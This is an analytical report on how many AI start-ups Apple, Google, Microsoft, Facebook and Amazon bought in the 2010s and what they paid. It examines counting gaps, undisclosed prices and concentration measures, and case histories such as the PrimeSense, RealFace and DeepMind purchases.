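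Any count of the AI companies among those 45 is a guess. CB Insights found 20 AI purchases by Apple, equal to a little under a quarter of the deals on S&P's list for the same years. At that rate, about ten of the missing companies would be AI start-ups. The true number could be well above ten, because databases tend to overlook small research teams with no product. It could also be lower, since some of the missing deals may have been purchases of patents or equipment that Cook loosely described as companies.

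Apple's purchases also came in bursts. According to The Week's *Apple's acquisitions*, Apple bought 20 to 25 companies in the six months to May 2019, about one a week and well over twice the six-year average. If a count starts or ends near such a burst, moving its dates by a few months can change the total a lot.

### Prices that nobody publishes

Most acquirers never state what they paid. Jin and colleagues (2025) found prices for only 13,992 (24 percent) of the 57,804 majority purchases of technology companies that S&P recorded from 2010 to 2023.

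Listed firms have to disclose the size of a deal only if it is "material", meaning that it matters to investors. A deal is usually material if it raises a key figure for the acquirer, such as revenue or assets, by at least 20 percent, although strategic importance can also count. To meet this threshold on revenue, a company that Google bought would have needed sales of nearly $6 billion in 2010 and more than $36 billion in 2020. No AI start-up of the decade had sales close to either figure.

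Prices are therefore scarcer for the Big Five than for other acquirers. The same paper has prices for about 83 of the Big Five's 582 deals, or 14 percent.

Those 83 deals are an unrepresentative minority of purchases, since a price usually becomes public because the deal was large or somebody involved wanted the number known. Jin and colleagues sorted the Big Five's deals into three groups, according to whether the firm had already bought a company in the same category or went on to buy another. The median disclosed prices in these groups were about $208 million, $210 million and $380 million. In the FTC's data, which came from the firms themselves, the median was under $25 million. The FTC's list lacks the notified deals and S&P's runs four years longer, but these differences are far too small to explain a gap of eight times or more.

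Averages are a worse guide to typical prices than medians because a few huge deals pull them up. In the same three groups, the average prices were about $2.4 billion, $1.3 billion and $3.6 billion. S&P's AI category shows the same effect. Acquirers' first purchases there were fairly cheap, but their later ones averaged over $1 billion where they disclosed a price.

Multiplying the average disclosed price by the number of deals gives implausible totals. Jin and colleagues report an average disclosed value of about $1 billion for Apple's deals, which would imply $100 billion for the 100 Apple acquisitions in S&P's data. But Apple's ten largest purchases together cost far less than the $13.7 billion that Amazon paid for the grocery chain Whole Foods, according to MyJoyOnline. To reach $100 billion, the other 90 would have to average more than $950 million each, over twice the price of Shazam,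 one of Apple's best-known purchases.

A single large deal can distort an average. According to its accounts, Google paid $12.4 billion for the phone maker Motorola Mobility in 2012 and a combined $1.17 billion for 52 other deals, an average of about $22.5 million each. Including Motorola raises the year's average to $256 million, which represents neither the Motorola purchase nor the smaller ones.

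### Prices in dispute

Press reports may disagree even on a published price. Figures for DeepMind include $400 million, $500 million, "over $600 million" and $650 million. The trade publication CIO Dive printed the $500 million figure in a price list compiled by the electronics distributor RS Components, and Vanian gives "over $600 million".

Google's accounts don't show which of the four reported prices for DeepMind is correct. According to a company filing reported by the Macau Daily Times, Google spent $3.2 billion on Nest Labs, a maker of thermostats and smoke alarms, in the first half of 2014, and another $1 billion on all its other acquisitions. Google had announced the DeepMind deal in January. If it had completed and paid for the purchase by June, the price cannot have been much above $1 billion, which is consistent with all four figures.

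Some of the disagreement may come from exchange rates. A pound was worth about $1.65 in early 2014, so £400 million would have been about $660 million, and a reporter who mixed up the currencies could have turned the highest figure into the lowest. Sources also probably differ in what they count as part of the price. Most of the Big Five's unreported deals promised deferred pay to founders and key staff. One source may give only the money paid at closing, while another adds everything the sellers could earn later.

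The $775 million that lists of AI acquisitions give as the price of Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, is a provisional figure. Amazon announced in 2012 that it would buy the company for about $775 million in cash, "as adjusted for the assumption of options and other items". Kiva's employees held options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. When an acquirer takes over such options, part of the price reaches the employees later and in another form. The cost that Amazon finally recorded, after these adjustments and the closing of the deal, may differ from $775 million.

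Two different prices for Nest are correct. Google's *Subsequent Events*, a note to its accounts, gives a total purchase price of $3.2 billion, which includes the value of the roughly 12 percent stake that Google already owned. Valued in proportion, that stake was worth about $380 million, so Google paid other shareholders about $2.8 billion in 2014. The $3.2 billion figure is the better guide to what Google thought Nest was worth.

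### Why totals in dollars fail

Any total for spending on AI start-ups has all these problems, and it also depends on which companies are counted. Four of the five prices in CIO Dive's list add up to just under $3 billion. Facebook bought CTRL-Labs, which developed a wristband for controlling computers, for $1 billion in 2019. Amazon bought Kiva for $775 million, Uber bought the self-driving truck company Otto for $680 million in 2016, and Google bought DeepMind for $500 million.

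The fifth company on the list is Nest. Its thermostat learned its owner's habits, so analysts could classify Nest as either an AI company or a maker of household devices. Mobileye, which makes cameras and software that help drivers avoid collisions, is not on the list, though Intel agreed to pay about $15.3 billion for it in 2017. Its product depends on interpreting images, so it meets most definitions of an AI company. But it was already publicly traded, so it was not a start-up in the sense of a young private company.

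| Companies included | Total | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-Labs, Kiva, Otto, DeepMind | $2.96 billion | $728 million |
| The same four and Nest | $6.16 billion | $775 million |
| The same five and Mobileye | $21.46 billion | $888 million |

Two decisions about definitions raise the total from about $3 billion to about $21 billion. The dispute over DeepMind's price matters much less, since using $400 million or $650 million instead of $500 million changes the total by at most $150 million. When reading a total for AI acquisitions, it is therefore more useful to check for the two or three largest companies first and the exactness of the prices second. Whether to count Otto is a further question, because its buyer, Uber, is not one of the seven firms whose purchases usually interest people who quote such totals.

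Adding Nest and Mobileye raises the median much less, by 22 percent, because it depends on the order of the prices and not on how far the largest is from the rest. The median of disclosed prices still far overstates the typical price, because the cheap deals are missing from the sample. All six prices in this example are at least 20 times the upper limit of the range that contains the FTC's median.

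Analysts who want a total must also decide how to handle deals with no price, and their choice can determine the result. In 2025, Jin and colleagues tested a proposal to review a firm's purchases in one category as a group. They counted the groups whose combined value would pass the reporting threshold although no single deal in them did. For the Big Five, they found one such group out of 101 when they treated every missing price as zero, and 18 when they replaced each missing price with that year's average for deals below the threshold.

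Grouping deals into size bands avoids much of this trouble. A firm that will not publish a price may still tell a regulator which band the price falls in, and disagreement over the exact figure rarely changes a deal's band. For example, the DeepMind deal is above the reporting threshold at any of the four prices given for it.

The price bands also give a range for the total cost of the FTC's 522 deals below the threshold. They cost at least $6.2 billion, if every price was at the bottom of its band, and at most about $13.3 billion, if every price was at the top. Even the higher figure is less than the $19 billion that Facebook paid for the messaging service WhatsApp. The 94 deals above the threshold cost at least another $6 billion, but their band has no top, so the data give no upper limit on what the five firms spent.

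## How fast the number of deals grew, and who was buying

The number of AI companies acquired rose about sevenfold in the second half of the decade, while the number of companies of all kinds acquired by the Big Five hardly changed. The table shows three yearly series.

| Year | CB Insights: AI companies, any buyer | Corrigan and colleagues: AI companies, one party American | FTC: unreported Big Five deals, all industries |
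|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | – | 52 |
| 2011 | – | – | 53 |
| 2012 | – | – | 43 |
| 2013 | about 25 | – | 63 |
| 2014 | – | 34 | 79 |
| 2015 | – | 39 | 74 |
| 2016 | – | 71 | 63 |
| 2017 | about 120 | 128 | 70 |
| 2018 | 166 | 179 | 66 |
| 2019 | 140+ (to August) | 233 | 64 |

The middle column adds purchases by AI companies to purchases by all other companies. The FTC column leaves out hiring events and patent purchases.

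### Reading the growth rates

In CB Insights' data, the number of deals grew more than sixfold between 2013 and 2018, or at least 43 percent a year. In Corrigan and colleagues' figures, it rose from 34 to 233, or 47 percent a year, doubling about every 22 months.

Both rates look high partly because the starting numbers were small. The yearly increases in Corrigan and colleagues' series were 5, 32, 57, 51 and 54 deals. From 2017 on, the annual total rose by a fairly steady 50 or so deals, so percentage growth fell from 80 percent in 2017 to 30 percent in 2019. Growth of 47 percent in 2020 would have meant about 340 deals that year, but there were 239.

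The Big Five's unreported deals peaked at 79 in 2014 and were a fifth lower by 2019. The firms still averaged 67 of these deals a year from 2015 to 2019, up from 53 a year from 2010 to 2013. Jin and colleagues found that deals also peaked in 2014 in S&P's data, which include those the firms reported to the agencies, so leaving out the reported deals does not explain the peak.

### Who made the extra purchases

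The FTC series covers different buyers and targets from the other two, and its flat total hides some increase in the Big Five's AI purchases. Their purchases of internet companies peaked in 2011 and those of mobile companies in 2015, so AI purchases could rise without raising the total. But the Big Five bought too few AI companies to account for the growth in the other two series.

Cohen's *Apple Acquires More AI Startups Than Any Other Tech Company* gives CB Insights' figures for purchases up to 2019: 20 by Apple, 14 by Google, 10 by Microsoft, 8 by Facebook and 7 by Amazon. These 59 purchases make up about 9 percent of the 635 deals. The yearly number of deals rose by about 140 between 2013 and 2018. Even if the five firms had made all 59 of their purchases in 2018, other buyers would account for more than 80 of the extra 140 deals. The five firms in fact spread their purchases over the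 decade, so other buyers must have contributed much more than that.

The Big Five's share is even smaller in Corrigan and colleagues' figures for 2014 to 2023, at 89 of 2,010 purchases, or 4.4 percent. Adding Intel and IBM raises it to 6 percent.

Even so, 9 percent is a large share for five companies. Jin and colleagues found that the Big Five made 595 of roughly 41,800 purchases of technology companies from 2010 to 2020, or 1.4 percent. The databases use different rules, so the comparison is rough, but the five firms clearly accounted for a larger share of AI purchases than of technology purchases in general.

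CB Insights attributes part of the growth to a wider range of buyers. In 2018 the drug company Roche paid $1.9 billion for Flatiron Health, a cancer start-up. In 2019 McDonald's paid $300 million for Dynamic Yield, whose software tailors offers to each customer, and Nike bought Celect, which helps shops manage their stock. Of the 635 start-ups acquired, 67 worked in retail and consumer goods, more than in any other industry, thanks to a record year in 2018.

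Companies outside the technology industry also commonly bought technology companies. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2024) found in *M&A and Technological Expansion* that 13.1 percent of companies listed on North American stock exchanges bought at least one technology company between 2010 and 2020, and that the buyers came from many sectors. Most of the targets were outside the buyer's core business. The paper concluded that firms bought technology companies partly because competition in their core business had increased.

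Corrigan and colleagues' data only weakly support the idea that the mix of buyers changed. The researchers report that purchases of AI companies by non-AI companies grew from 10 percent of their dataset in 2014 to about 45 percent in 2023, but more than half of that dataset consists of AI companies buying non-AI companies. Among purchases of AI companies alone, non-AI buyers made 25 of 34 in 2014 and 173 of 233 in 2019, which is 74 percent in both years. Purchases by each group of buyers grew nearly sevenfold over that period. The "non-AI" label is also a poor guide to whether a buyer came from outside the technology industry, because it covers Apple, and over half of the non-AI buyers were in information technology.

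### How concentrated the buying was

According to Cohen, 489 companies made the 635 purchases, and 431 of them bought only one AI company. The other 58 made 204 purchases, an average of 3.5 each. Corrigan and colleagues found a similar pattern over a later period. Of the 1,446 buyers they counted, 82 percent bought one AI company, and only 12 bought ten or more.

The Herfindahl index measures this spread as a single number, the sum of the squares of each buyer's percentage share of the deals. Apple's 20 deals are 3.15 percent of 635, and the square of 3.15 is 9.9. A company with one deal has a share of 0.157 percent, and its square is about 0.025. All 431 one-time buyers together add only slightly more to the index than Apple does alone.

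| Buyers | Deals | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 20 | 9.9 |
| Google | 14 | 4.9 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 2.5 |
| Facebook | 8 | 1.6 |
| Amazon | 7 | 1.2 |
| Intel | 7 | 1.2 |
| 52 buyers with two to six deals each | 138 | 9.4 to 11.8 |
| 431 buyers with one deal each | 431 | 10.7 |
| Total | 635 | 41 to 44 |

CB Insights gives Intel's total only as "7+", so the table uses seven. The range for the 52 buyers in the middle group covers every possible way of dividing their 138 deals.

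About 235 equally active buyers would produce an index of 41 to 44. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its index, usually calculated from sales, is above 1,800. Even if CB Insights had missed half of the Big Five's AI purchases and none of anyone else's, the index would still be below 90.

A more important limit is that an index based on deal counts gives every purchase the same weight, whatever its price. If 100 buyers each bought one company, the index would be 100 counted by deals. But if 99 of them paid $10 million each and the last paid $1.9 billion, as Roche did for Flatiron, the index would be more than 4,300 counted by dollars, because one buyer did about two-thirds of the spending. Nobody can calculate the dollar version for the real deals because most prices are secret.

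The index also pools all AI companies. A retailer that buys stock-control software is not competing for the same thing as a firm that buys a speech laboratory, so a few buyers might dominate one speciality while the overall index stays near 40. Corrigan and colleagues make a similar point about AI in general, and add that a single purchase, such as Google's of DeepMind, can have an outsized effect on a particular market. Because the index uses only each buyer's share of purchases, it would stay the same if every buyer doubled its purchases.

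The number of one-time buyers can also be misleading. A company that made its first AI purchase in the summer of 2019 had little time to make a second before the count ended. A one-time buyer may also have bought many companies that do not work on AI. Jin and colleagues found that serial acquisitions, meaning repeated purchases by one firm in the same narrow category, made up 24 to 37 percent of majority purchases of technology companies from 2010 to 2023.

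The same researchers also used a count-based Herfindahl index to measure how widely each top acquirer spread its purchases across some 200 categories of technology. The Big Five averaged 455 and 25 other large technology companies averaged 1,700, which means the Big Five bought across a much wider range of businesses. The index does not measure the Big Five's share of all deals.

### More AI companies, or a larger share sold

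The number of AI companies bought in a year is the number that exist multiplied by the share that buyers acquire. Purchases can double because there are twice as many companies, because buyers acquire twice the share, or because both increase.

The number of AI companies grew. The number founded each year in the United States rose 75 percent between 2014 and 2017, then stayed near that level until another jump in 2023, according to Corrigan and colleagues. But the calculation requires the total number of companies in existence, which nobody has published on the same basis.

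Suppose that founders started 100 AI companies in 2014 and steadily more each year until they started 175 in 2017, and that none closed. If 1,000 AI companies already existed at the start of 2014, the total would have grown 1.4 times between the end of 2014 and the end of 2017. Purchases grew 3.8 times over those years, from 34 to 128, so the share of companies bought each year would have risen about 2.7 times. If only 200 companies existed at the start, the total would have grown 2.5 times and the share bought about 1.5 times. With closures, the number of companies would have grown more slowly, so the share bought would have risen more.

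Likewise, acquisitions could keep rising after 2017 even when the number of start-ups founded each year had levelled off, because each year's new companies still added to the total.

The recorded number of AI acquisitions can grow simply because databases label more companies as AI. Suppose that buyers acquire 1,000 software companies every year. If databases label 3 percent of them as AI at first and 15 percent five years later, the annual count of AI acquisitions rises from 30 to 150.

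As a rough check, Corrigan and colleagues' yearly table shows that purchases of non-AI companies by AI companies rose 18 percent, from 212 in 2014 to 251 in 2019. A general boom in dealmaking among these buyers therefore cannot explain the sevenfold rise in their purchases of AI companies, though a change in how companies were labelled might explain part of it. The same buyers' total purchases rose from 221 in 2014 to 311 in 2019, and the share labelled AI rose from 4 percent to 19 percent, but the data do not show how much of that increase in share came from a real change in what they bought.

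If one labelling rule covered both purchases and existing companies, relabelling would distort the share less, because a relabelled company would be counted in both numbers. The best-known yearly series on new AI companies, Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), does not match Corrigan and colleagues' rule. It takes its figures from the AI Index's keyword search and covers only companies that raised more than $1.5 million.

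### After 2019

Corrigan and colleagues counted about as many AI purchases in 2020 as in 2019, whereas CB Insights recorded a fall of about a third. Corrigan and colleagues' count then jumped to 445 in 2021 before falling to 340 in 2022 and 301 in 2023. Purchases in most industries also rose in 2021 and dipped in 2022, so the researchers point to economy-wide causes such as interest rates and the pandemic, though they don't claim to have identified the exact causes.

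Growth has since resumed. CB Insights counted 177 AI acquisitions in the second quarter of 2025, about twice the quarterly average of 89 since 2020 (Crowdfund Insider, *Tech Exits in H1 2025*, 2025). S&P counted 445 American deals driven by AI in 2022, 489 in 2024 and more than 600 in 2025 (CFO Dive, 2026). CB Insights (2026) reports 447 AI exits in the second quarter of 2026, but this figure is not directly comparable with the 177 a year earlier because exits include stock-market listings as well as sales.

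Over the same period, the Big Five bought far fewer companies. Bottan and Gautier found 153 purchases by the five firms in Crunchbase for 2015 to 2017 and 47 for 2022 to July 2025, a fall from 51 a year to about 13. Purchases of AI companies fell by half, from about 28 to about 14, but their share of the total rose from 18 percent to 29 percent because purchases in other fields fell even faster. Mobile companies, for example, went from a fifth of the total to none.

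Purchases of very young companies fell the most. The Big Five's purchases of start-ups, which Bottan and Gautier define as companies at most three years old with at most 50 employees, dropped from 62 to 5. The firms bought more start-ups in 2015 alone than from 2018 to July 2025. The decline probably began earlier, since the FTC found that purchases of companies under five years old mostly decreased after 2014.

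Bottan and Gautier suggest that the firms may have preferred less risky, established companies or been responding to regulators' growing concern about purchases of young competitors. Some deals may also have moved to subsidiaries, which their data leave out. In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, an article for the Dutch research group SOMO, Çavuş blames high interest rates and tougher American merger enforcement for the low point. SOMO's tracker lists about 48 Big Five deals in 2019, 13 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. Fifteen of the 2025 deals involved AI-related markets, including chips and data centres.

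PitchBook's *Building, backing, and buying AI in 2026* (2026) reports 33 purchases by the Big Five in 2017 and 12 in the part of 2026 it covers, and says the companies increasingly prefer to build AI themselves or invest in other companies. Its 2017 figure is less than half of the FTC's 70, which includes asset purchases and minority stakes, so counts from different sources should not be combined into one series. Comparisons over time are safer within one source, such as Bottan and Gautier's data, which cover both the mid-2010s and the early 2020s.

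Other technology companies bought more in the meantime. Salesforce, which sells business software, bought 10 AI companies in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Sector Remains Steady with Consistent VC Inflows, Shifting Deal Dynamics* (2026). Corrigan and colleagues found that it had bought the same number in the ten years to 2023.

The later counts have the same gaps as the earlier ones. SOMO leaves out most deals in which a firm hires a company's staff and licenses its technology, unless the firm reported them under the European Union's Digital Markets Act. The counts also don't reflect price. SOMO lists Google's $32 billion purchase of the cloud-security company Wiz under 2025, when the companies announced it, and CB Insights (2026) lists it among AI purchases in the first quarter of 2026, when the sale closed. Each counts it as one deal, although it cost more than twice the maximum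 the Big Five could have paid for all 522 of the smaller deals in the FTC's study.

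## What Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook bought

Apple made the most AI purchases in every count that runs past 2018, and Google made the most in the earlier ones. The table compares four counts for the seven large buyers. Three are successive editions of CB Insights' count, which starts in 2010, and the fourth is Corrigan and colleagues' count from PitchBook data.

| Firm | CB Insights, to June 2018 | CB Insights, to August 2019 | CB Insights, to May 2021 | Corrigan and colleagues, 2014 to 2023 |
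|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 13 | 20 | 29 | 30 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 14 | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 10 | 13 | 21 |
| Facebook (Meta) | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Amazon | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Intel | 5 | 7 or more | not given | 17 |
| IBM | under 4 | not given | not given | 14 |

The June 2018 figures come from Vanian, and the August 2019 figures for Facebook and Amazon come from Cohen. Boing Boing describes the 2018 list as covering companies with four or more purchases, and IBM is not on it. Each CB Insights column includes the deals in the column before it, so adding the columns would count many deals two or three times.

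Even counts from the same database can differ. Quartz's *The biggest AI acquisitions by Apple and other Big Tech firms* gives a PitchBook total of 88 AI purchases over two decades by the Big Five and the chip maker Nvidia. Corrigan and colleagues, also using PitchBook, found 89 by the Big Five alone in one decade. They did an additional keyword search, which probably explains some of the difference.

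### How Apple overtook Google

Google was well ahead until 2017. Its total then almost stopped rising, while Apple's kept growing.

| Count published | Count starts | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2011 | nearly 10 | 3 |
| Early 2017 | 2012 | 11 | 7 |
| June 2018 | 2010 | 14 | 13 |
| August 2019 | 2010 | 14 | 20 |
| May 2021 | 2010 | 15 | 29 |

The 2016 row comes from CB Insights. For early 2017, Google's figure comes from Fox Business' *These 2 Tech Companies Have Made the Most AI Acquisitions* and Apple's comes from that year's edition of CB Insights. McLaughlin and Sullivan also found an early lead for Google in a separate count, *Google’s Relentless AI Appetite*, in which Google bought nine AI start-ups between January 2014 and November 2016, nearly twice as many as Apple.

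Apple caught up in 2017. VRROOM names four companies that Apple bought that year: RealFace (face recognition), Lattice (data extraction), SensoMotoric Instruments (eye tracking) and Regaind (photo analysis). Apple also hired the team of a fifth, Init.ai. Between June 2018 and August 2019, Apple's total rose by seven and Google's did not change.

One or two borderline cases would not change that result. Adding Kaggle, which CB Insights left out in 2018, would give Google 15 acquisitions to Apple's 20. But Google's unchanged total looks slightly too low. Cohen lists Superpod, a question-and-answer app, among Google's purchases, and its sale became public only in early 2019, so CB Insights either did not count it or dropped an older deal from the list.

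Google may have slowed down because by 2017 it had two large AI research groups of its own and less need to buy. VRROOM suggests that Apple was making up lost ground, since critics had accused it of struggling in AI and its privacy rules kept it from building profiles of its users. That explanation fits the timing, but it is an outsider's guess. According to MyJoyOnline, Tim Cook told Apple's shareholders in 2021 that it bought companies mostly for their technology and talent.

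Corrigan and colleagues found that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook also bought younger AI companies than other buyers did, on average 4.8 years after founding against 7.4 years. They suggest that the four firms may have wanted to absorb potential competitors early, or may have understood AI better than other buyers and recognised promising companies sooner. The averages fit both explanations, so evidence of motive has to come from individual deals, mainly from what the buyer said at the time and what it did with the company afterwards.

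### Apple: speech, vision and machine-learning tools

Apple seldom says why it has bought a company. Its standard reply to reporters is that it buys smaller technology companies from time to time and "we generally do not discuss our purpose or plans". The purpose of most of its deals therefore has to be inferred from the target's business and Apple's later products.

Siri began at SRI International, a research institute in California, as an offshoot of a project funded by the US Defense Department to build a software assistant. SRI formed a company around the work in 2007, and the company released an iPhone app in February 2010. A user could ask for a table at a nearby restaurant, for example, and the app would interpret the request and pass it to a booking service. Apple bought the company about two months later. In October 2011 it withdrew the app and built Siri into the iPhone 4S.

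Apple clearly bought Siri for a product feature, since Siri already ran on the iPhone and kept its name after the purchase. Two of its founders, Dag Kittlaus and Adam Cheyer, left Apple within about two years and started another assistant company, Viv, which Samsung bought in 2016.

Apple went on to buy other speech companies. Novauris, a British company, worked on speech recognition. VocalIQ, which Apple bought in 2015, came out of the University of Cambridge and made software that learned from conversations how to respond. Cohen says Apple bought Novauris to improve Siri, and VRROOM says the same of the Init.ai team. Both claims are plausible because Siri was Apple's only large speech product.

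Siri still trailed its rivals after the purchases. Cohen cites an index of voice assistants, on a scale from −250 to 250, that gave Amazon's Alexa 110.2, Google's assistant 97.3 and Siri 38.3. The index measures how many people use an assistant and how many other companies support it, and Siri ran only on Apple's devices. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of whether the acquired companies made Siri better at understanding speech.

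Apple also bought tools for building machine-learning systems. In 2016 it acquired Turi, a Seattle company whose software helped programmers train models without much specialist knowledge. Apple released a free version, Turi Create, in December 2017. Lattice, which Apple bought in 2017 for a reported $200 million, turned "dark data", such as the contents of free text, into records that a computer can search. Apple has not publicly named a product that uses Lattice's work.

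Other links between acquisitions and products are inferred from similarity. Apple bought SensoMotoric Instruments, which made eye-tracking equipment, in 2017, and people control its Vision Pro headset partly by looking at things. The purchase may well have contributed to the headset, but Apple didn't release it until 2024. In 2019 Apple bought Drive.ai, which ran self-driving shuttles. Apple had been working on a car for several years, so the deal supported its entry into a new field. It abandoned the car in 2024.

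### Which purchase led to Face ID

Face ID, which Apple introduced on the iPhone X in 2017, unlocks the phone when its owner looks at it. The phone projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the face, measures the face's shape from the pattern and compares the result with a stored record.

CB Insights wrote in 2019 that Face ID "stems from Apple's M&A moves in chips and computer vision", naming only RealFace, and repeated the claim in its 2021 edition. Cohen also credits RealFace, along with Perceptio, which developed image recognition for phones. RealFace was a small Tel Aviv company founded in 2014. It had raised $1 million before Apple bought it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple acquires Israeli facial recognition startup RealFace* (2017).

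Apple's own executives credit a different Israeli company, PrimeSense, which Apple bought in November 2013. PrimeSense had developed the 3D motion tracking in Microsoft's first Kinect, a camera for playing video games with body movements. In a Mashable interview reprinted in TopNaija's *How Apple Built The iPhone X*, Dan Riccio, then Apple's head of hardware engineering, said that Apple had no particular use in mind when it bought PrimeSense. Its engineers first planned to use the depth sensor for light entertainment, such as cartoon characters that copy the user's expression. Riccio's team then tried combining the sensor with an infrared camera to recognise faces, and the results were better than they expected.

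The dates also point to PrimeSense rather than RealFace. Riccio said that Apple locked the iPhone X's design in November, which Cult of Mac's *Apple originally planned iPhone X for 2018* places in 2016. News of the RealFace purchase came out in February 2017, and MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Israeli Firm RealFace Specializing in Facial Recognition* (2017) called it unlikely that RealFace's technology would reach that year's phone. The estimated prices also point to PrimeSense, at $345 million compared with $2 million for RealFace.

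Johny Srouji, Apple's head of chips, said in November 2017 that the PrimeSense team had helped to develop Face ID, according to Calcalist's *Silicon is “Unforgiving,” Says Apple’s Chip Chief Johny Srouji*. Bloomberg Law's *Former Apple Engineers Launch ‘Visual Brain’ to Help Robots See* (2026) covers a new robotics company launched by leading members of the Face ID team, including Alexander Shpunt, one of PrimeSense's founders.

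RealFace's staff may still have contributed to the software, which engineers can change long after the hardware is fixed. According to Riccio, work on software and on the phone's AI processor cut the chance that a stranger's face would unlock the phone from one in 50,000 to one in a million. Apple's patent application *Biometric authentication techniques* (2021), which Biometric Update treats as one of the original Face ID patents, offers some evidence that RealFace's people were involved in this area. Its 24 named inventors include Gideon Littwin, whom SiliconANGLE identifies as RealFace's algorithm developer. Patent Leaderboard's *Gideon Littwin* also lists an earlier face-modelling patent that he shares with Adi Eckhouse Barzilai, a founder of RealFace.

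An inventor list doesn't show how much each person contributed or when. Littwin could have joined the work after the main design was finished, and Ynetnews reported in 2017 that Apple had not yet put RealFace's software into the iPhones it was then selling. On this evidence, PrimeSense supplied the core of Face ID, and RealFace at most helped refine it.

CB Insights seems to have credited RealFace with Face ID only after Apple announced the feature, when a face-recognition company was the obvious choice. In June 2017, before the announcement, it had filed RealFace under augmented and virtual reality and PrimeSense under chips. Its counting rules may also have contributed, because a list of AI purchases that treats PrimeSense as a chip company leaves out the more important deal. Quartz includes PrimeSense and calls it Apple's biggest AI deal, though more on the machine-learning side.

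PitchBook's *iPhone X* presents 17 purchases as the dealmaking behind the phone, going back to a processor company that Apple bought in 2008. Two of the 17, SensoMotoric Instruments and the image-sensor company InVisage, joined Apple in June and July 2017, months after the design was final. Cohen writes that the large firms' AI purchases can "almost always" be linked to a new product or feature. With enough products to choose from, an analyst can link nearly any acquired company to one of them, whether or not the product used its work.

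Accounts of why Apple bought PrimeSense have also changed. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) describes it as a start-up that Apple acquired to develop Face ID. If Riccio's account is right, Apple bought the company first and found that use for it later. A later product shows what the buyer gained from a purchase, but the buyer may have had a different purpose at the time, or no definite one.

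### Google: a research laboratory, an assistant and robots

Google's best-known AI purchases added researchers. Its 2013 purchase of DNNresearch, a company Geoffrey Hinton had formed with two students, also reportedly helped Google make major upgrades to image search, according to CB Insights.

Google's purchase of DeepMind was a much larger commitment. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn many kinds of task as people do. DeepMind combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and learns which actions raise it. In 2013 its researchers showed that a single system could learn seven Atari video games this way and beat a human expert at some of them.

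According to press reports, Facebook also held talks with DeepMind in 2013, and Google agreed to buy it in January 2014. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used the technology, and Google agreed. The laboratory stayed in London under Hassabis and continued to choose much of its own research. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI group.

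The evidence that the buyer wanted research capacity is stronger for Google's purchase of DeepMind than for any other deal in the decade. DeepMind had no customers or product at the time, and Google kept the team together to do research for years afterwards. Google found practical uses for the work only after the purchase, including more natural speech for its assistant and lower cooling bills in its data centres. CB Insights cites "Google's contributions to healthcare through DeepMind" as its example of a product that came out of an acquisition, but DeepMind's health work began in 2016, two years after the sale, so it is very unlikely to have been Google's reason for buying the company.

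Api.ai, which Google bought in September 2016, made a tool that let programmers add conversation to their own apps and devices. VRROOM says that it powered several of the Google Assistant's capabilities, but Google had announced the Assistant in May, so the Assistant did not originate with Api.ai. When Google announced the purchase, it stressed help for outside developers. It renamed the tool Dialogflow in 2017 and later sold it as a cloud service. Google therefore bought Api.ai for its product, which was at least as much a tool for developers as a feature of the Assistant.

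Google's reasons for its smaller deals are harder to determine. In 2016 it bought Moodstocks, a French company whose software recognised objects in pictures. In 2017 it bought AIMatter, a Belarusian company with a photo app, Fabby, and software for processing images on phones. Google could use both companies' work in its camera and search products, but it may have wanted only their engineers. It more clearly wanted Kaggle's product, since it kept the site running.

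Google's place in the rankings depends partly on whether robotics companies are counted. In the second half of 2013 Google bought eight robotics companies under Andy Rubin, who had previously run its Android phone software. They included Boston Dynamics, known for walking robots, Schaft, a Japanese maker of humanoid robots, and Industrial Perception, which made vision systems for robot arms. CB Insights' rule against hardware-focused robotics companies probably excluded most of the eight. If it excluded all of them, counting them would give Google 22 purchases by August 2019, two more than Apple. A looser rule might also add PrimeSense to Apple's total, but Google would still lead.

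Google bought eight robotics companies in half a year, when it sold no robotics products, which is strong evidence that it meant to enter a new field. Rubin left in 2014, and Google never released a robot based on the purchases. In 2017 it agreed to sell Boston Dynamics and Schaft to the Japanese investor SoftBank.

### Microsoft: conversation and industrial control

Microsoft's total AI acquisitions rose from 5 to 10 between June 2018 and August 2019, but it was already interested in conversation software before then. In 2016 it bought Genee, which scheduled meetings by exchanging messages with invitees, followed by Maluuba in January 2017 and Semantic Machines in May 2018.

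The Canadian company Maluuba began with an assistant app for phones, and CB Insights calls it a "voice assistant company". By the time Microsoft bought it, however, it also ran a laboratory in Montreal that worked on teaching computers to read a text and answer questions about it, with Yoshua Bengio as an adviser. Microsoft presented the purchase as an addition to its research on language, and the team became the core of Microsoft's research laboratory in Montreal. In June 2017 the team announced a system that had reached the maximum score in the video game Ms. Pac-Man by dividing the game among more than 150 small programs, each with its own goal, such as reaching one pellet or avoiding one ghost. This work had little to do with Microsoft's voice assistant, Cortana. Microsoft's statement and the team's later work both suggest that it bought Maluuba for research rather than for a product.

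Microsoft gained both technology and staff from Semantic Machines, a start-up in Berkeley, California. The company worked on assistants that could follow a conversation over several turns. If a user asked for a meeting on Tuesday and then said "make it an hour later", the system had to identify "it" as the meeting. Its staff included university researchers in language processing and Larry Gillick, former chief speech scientist for Siri at Apple. Microsoft said it would set up a centre for conversational AI in Berkeley around the team. In 2019 Microsoft demonstrated the technology as a future version of Cortana, and in 2020 the team published its method for tracking what a user wants. Microsoft withdrew the Cortana app from Windows in 2023.

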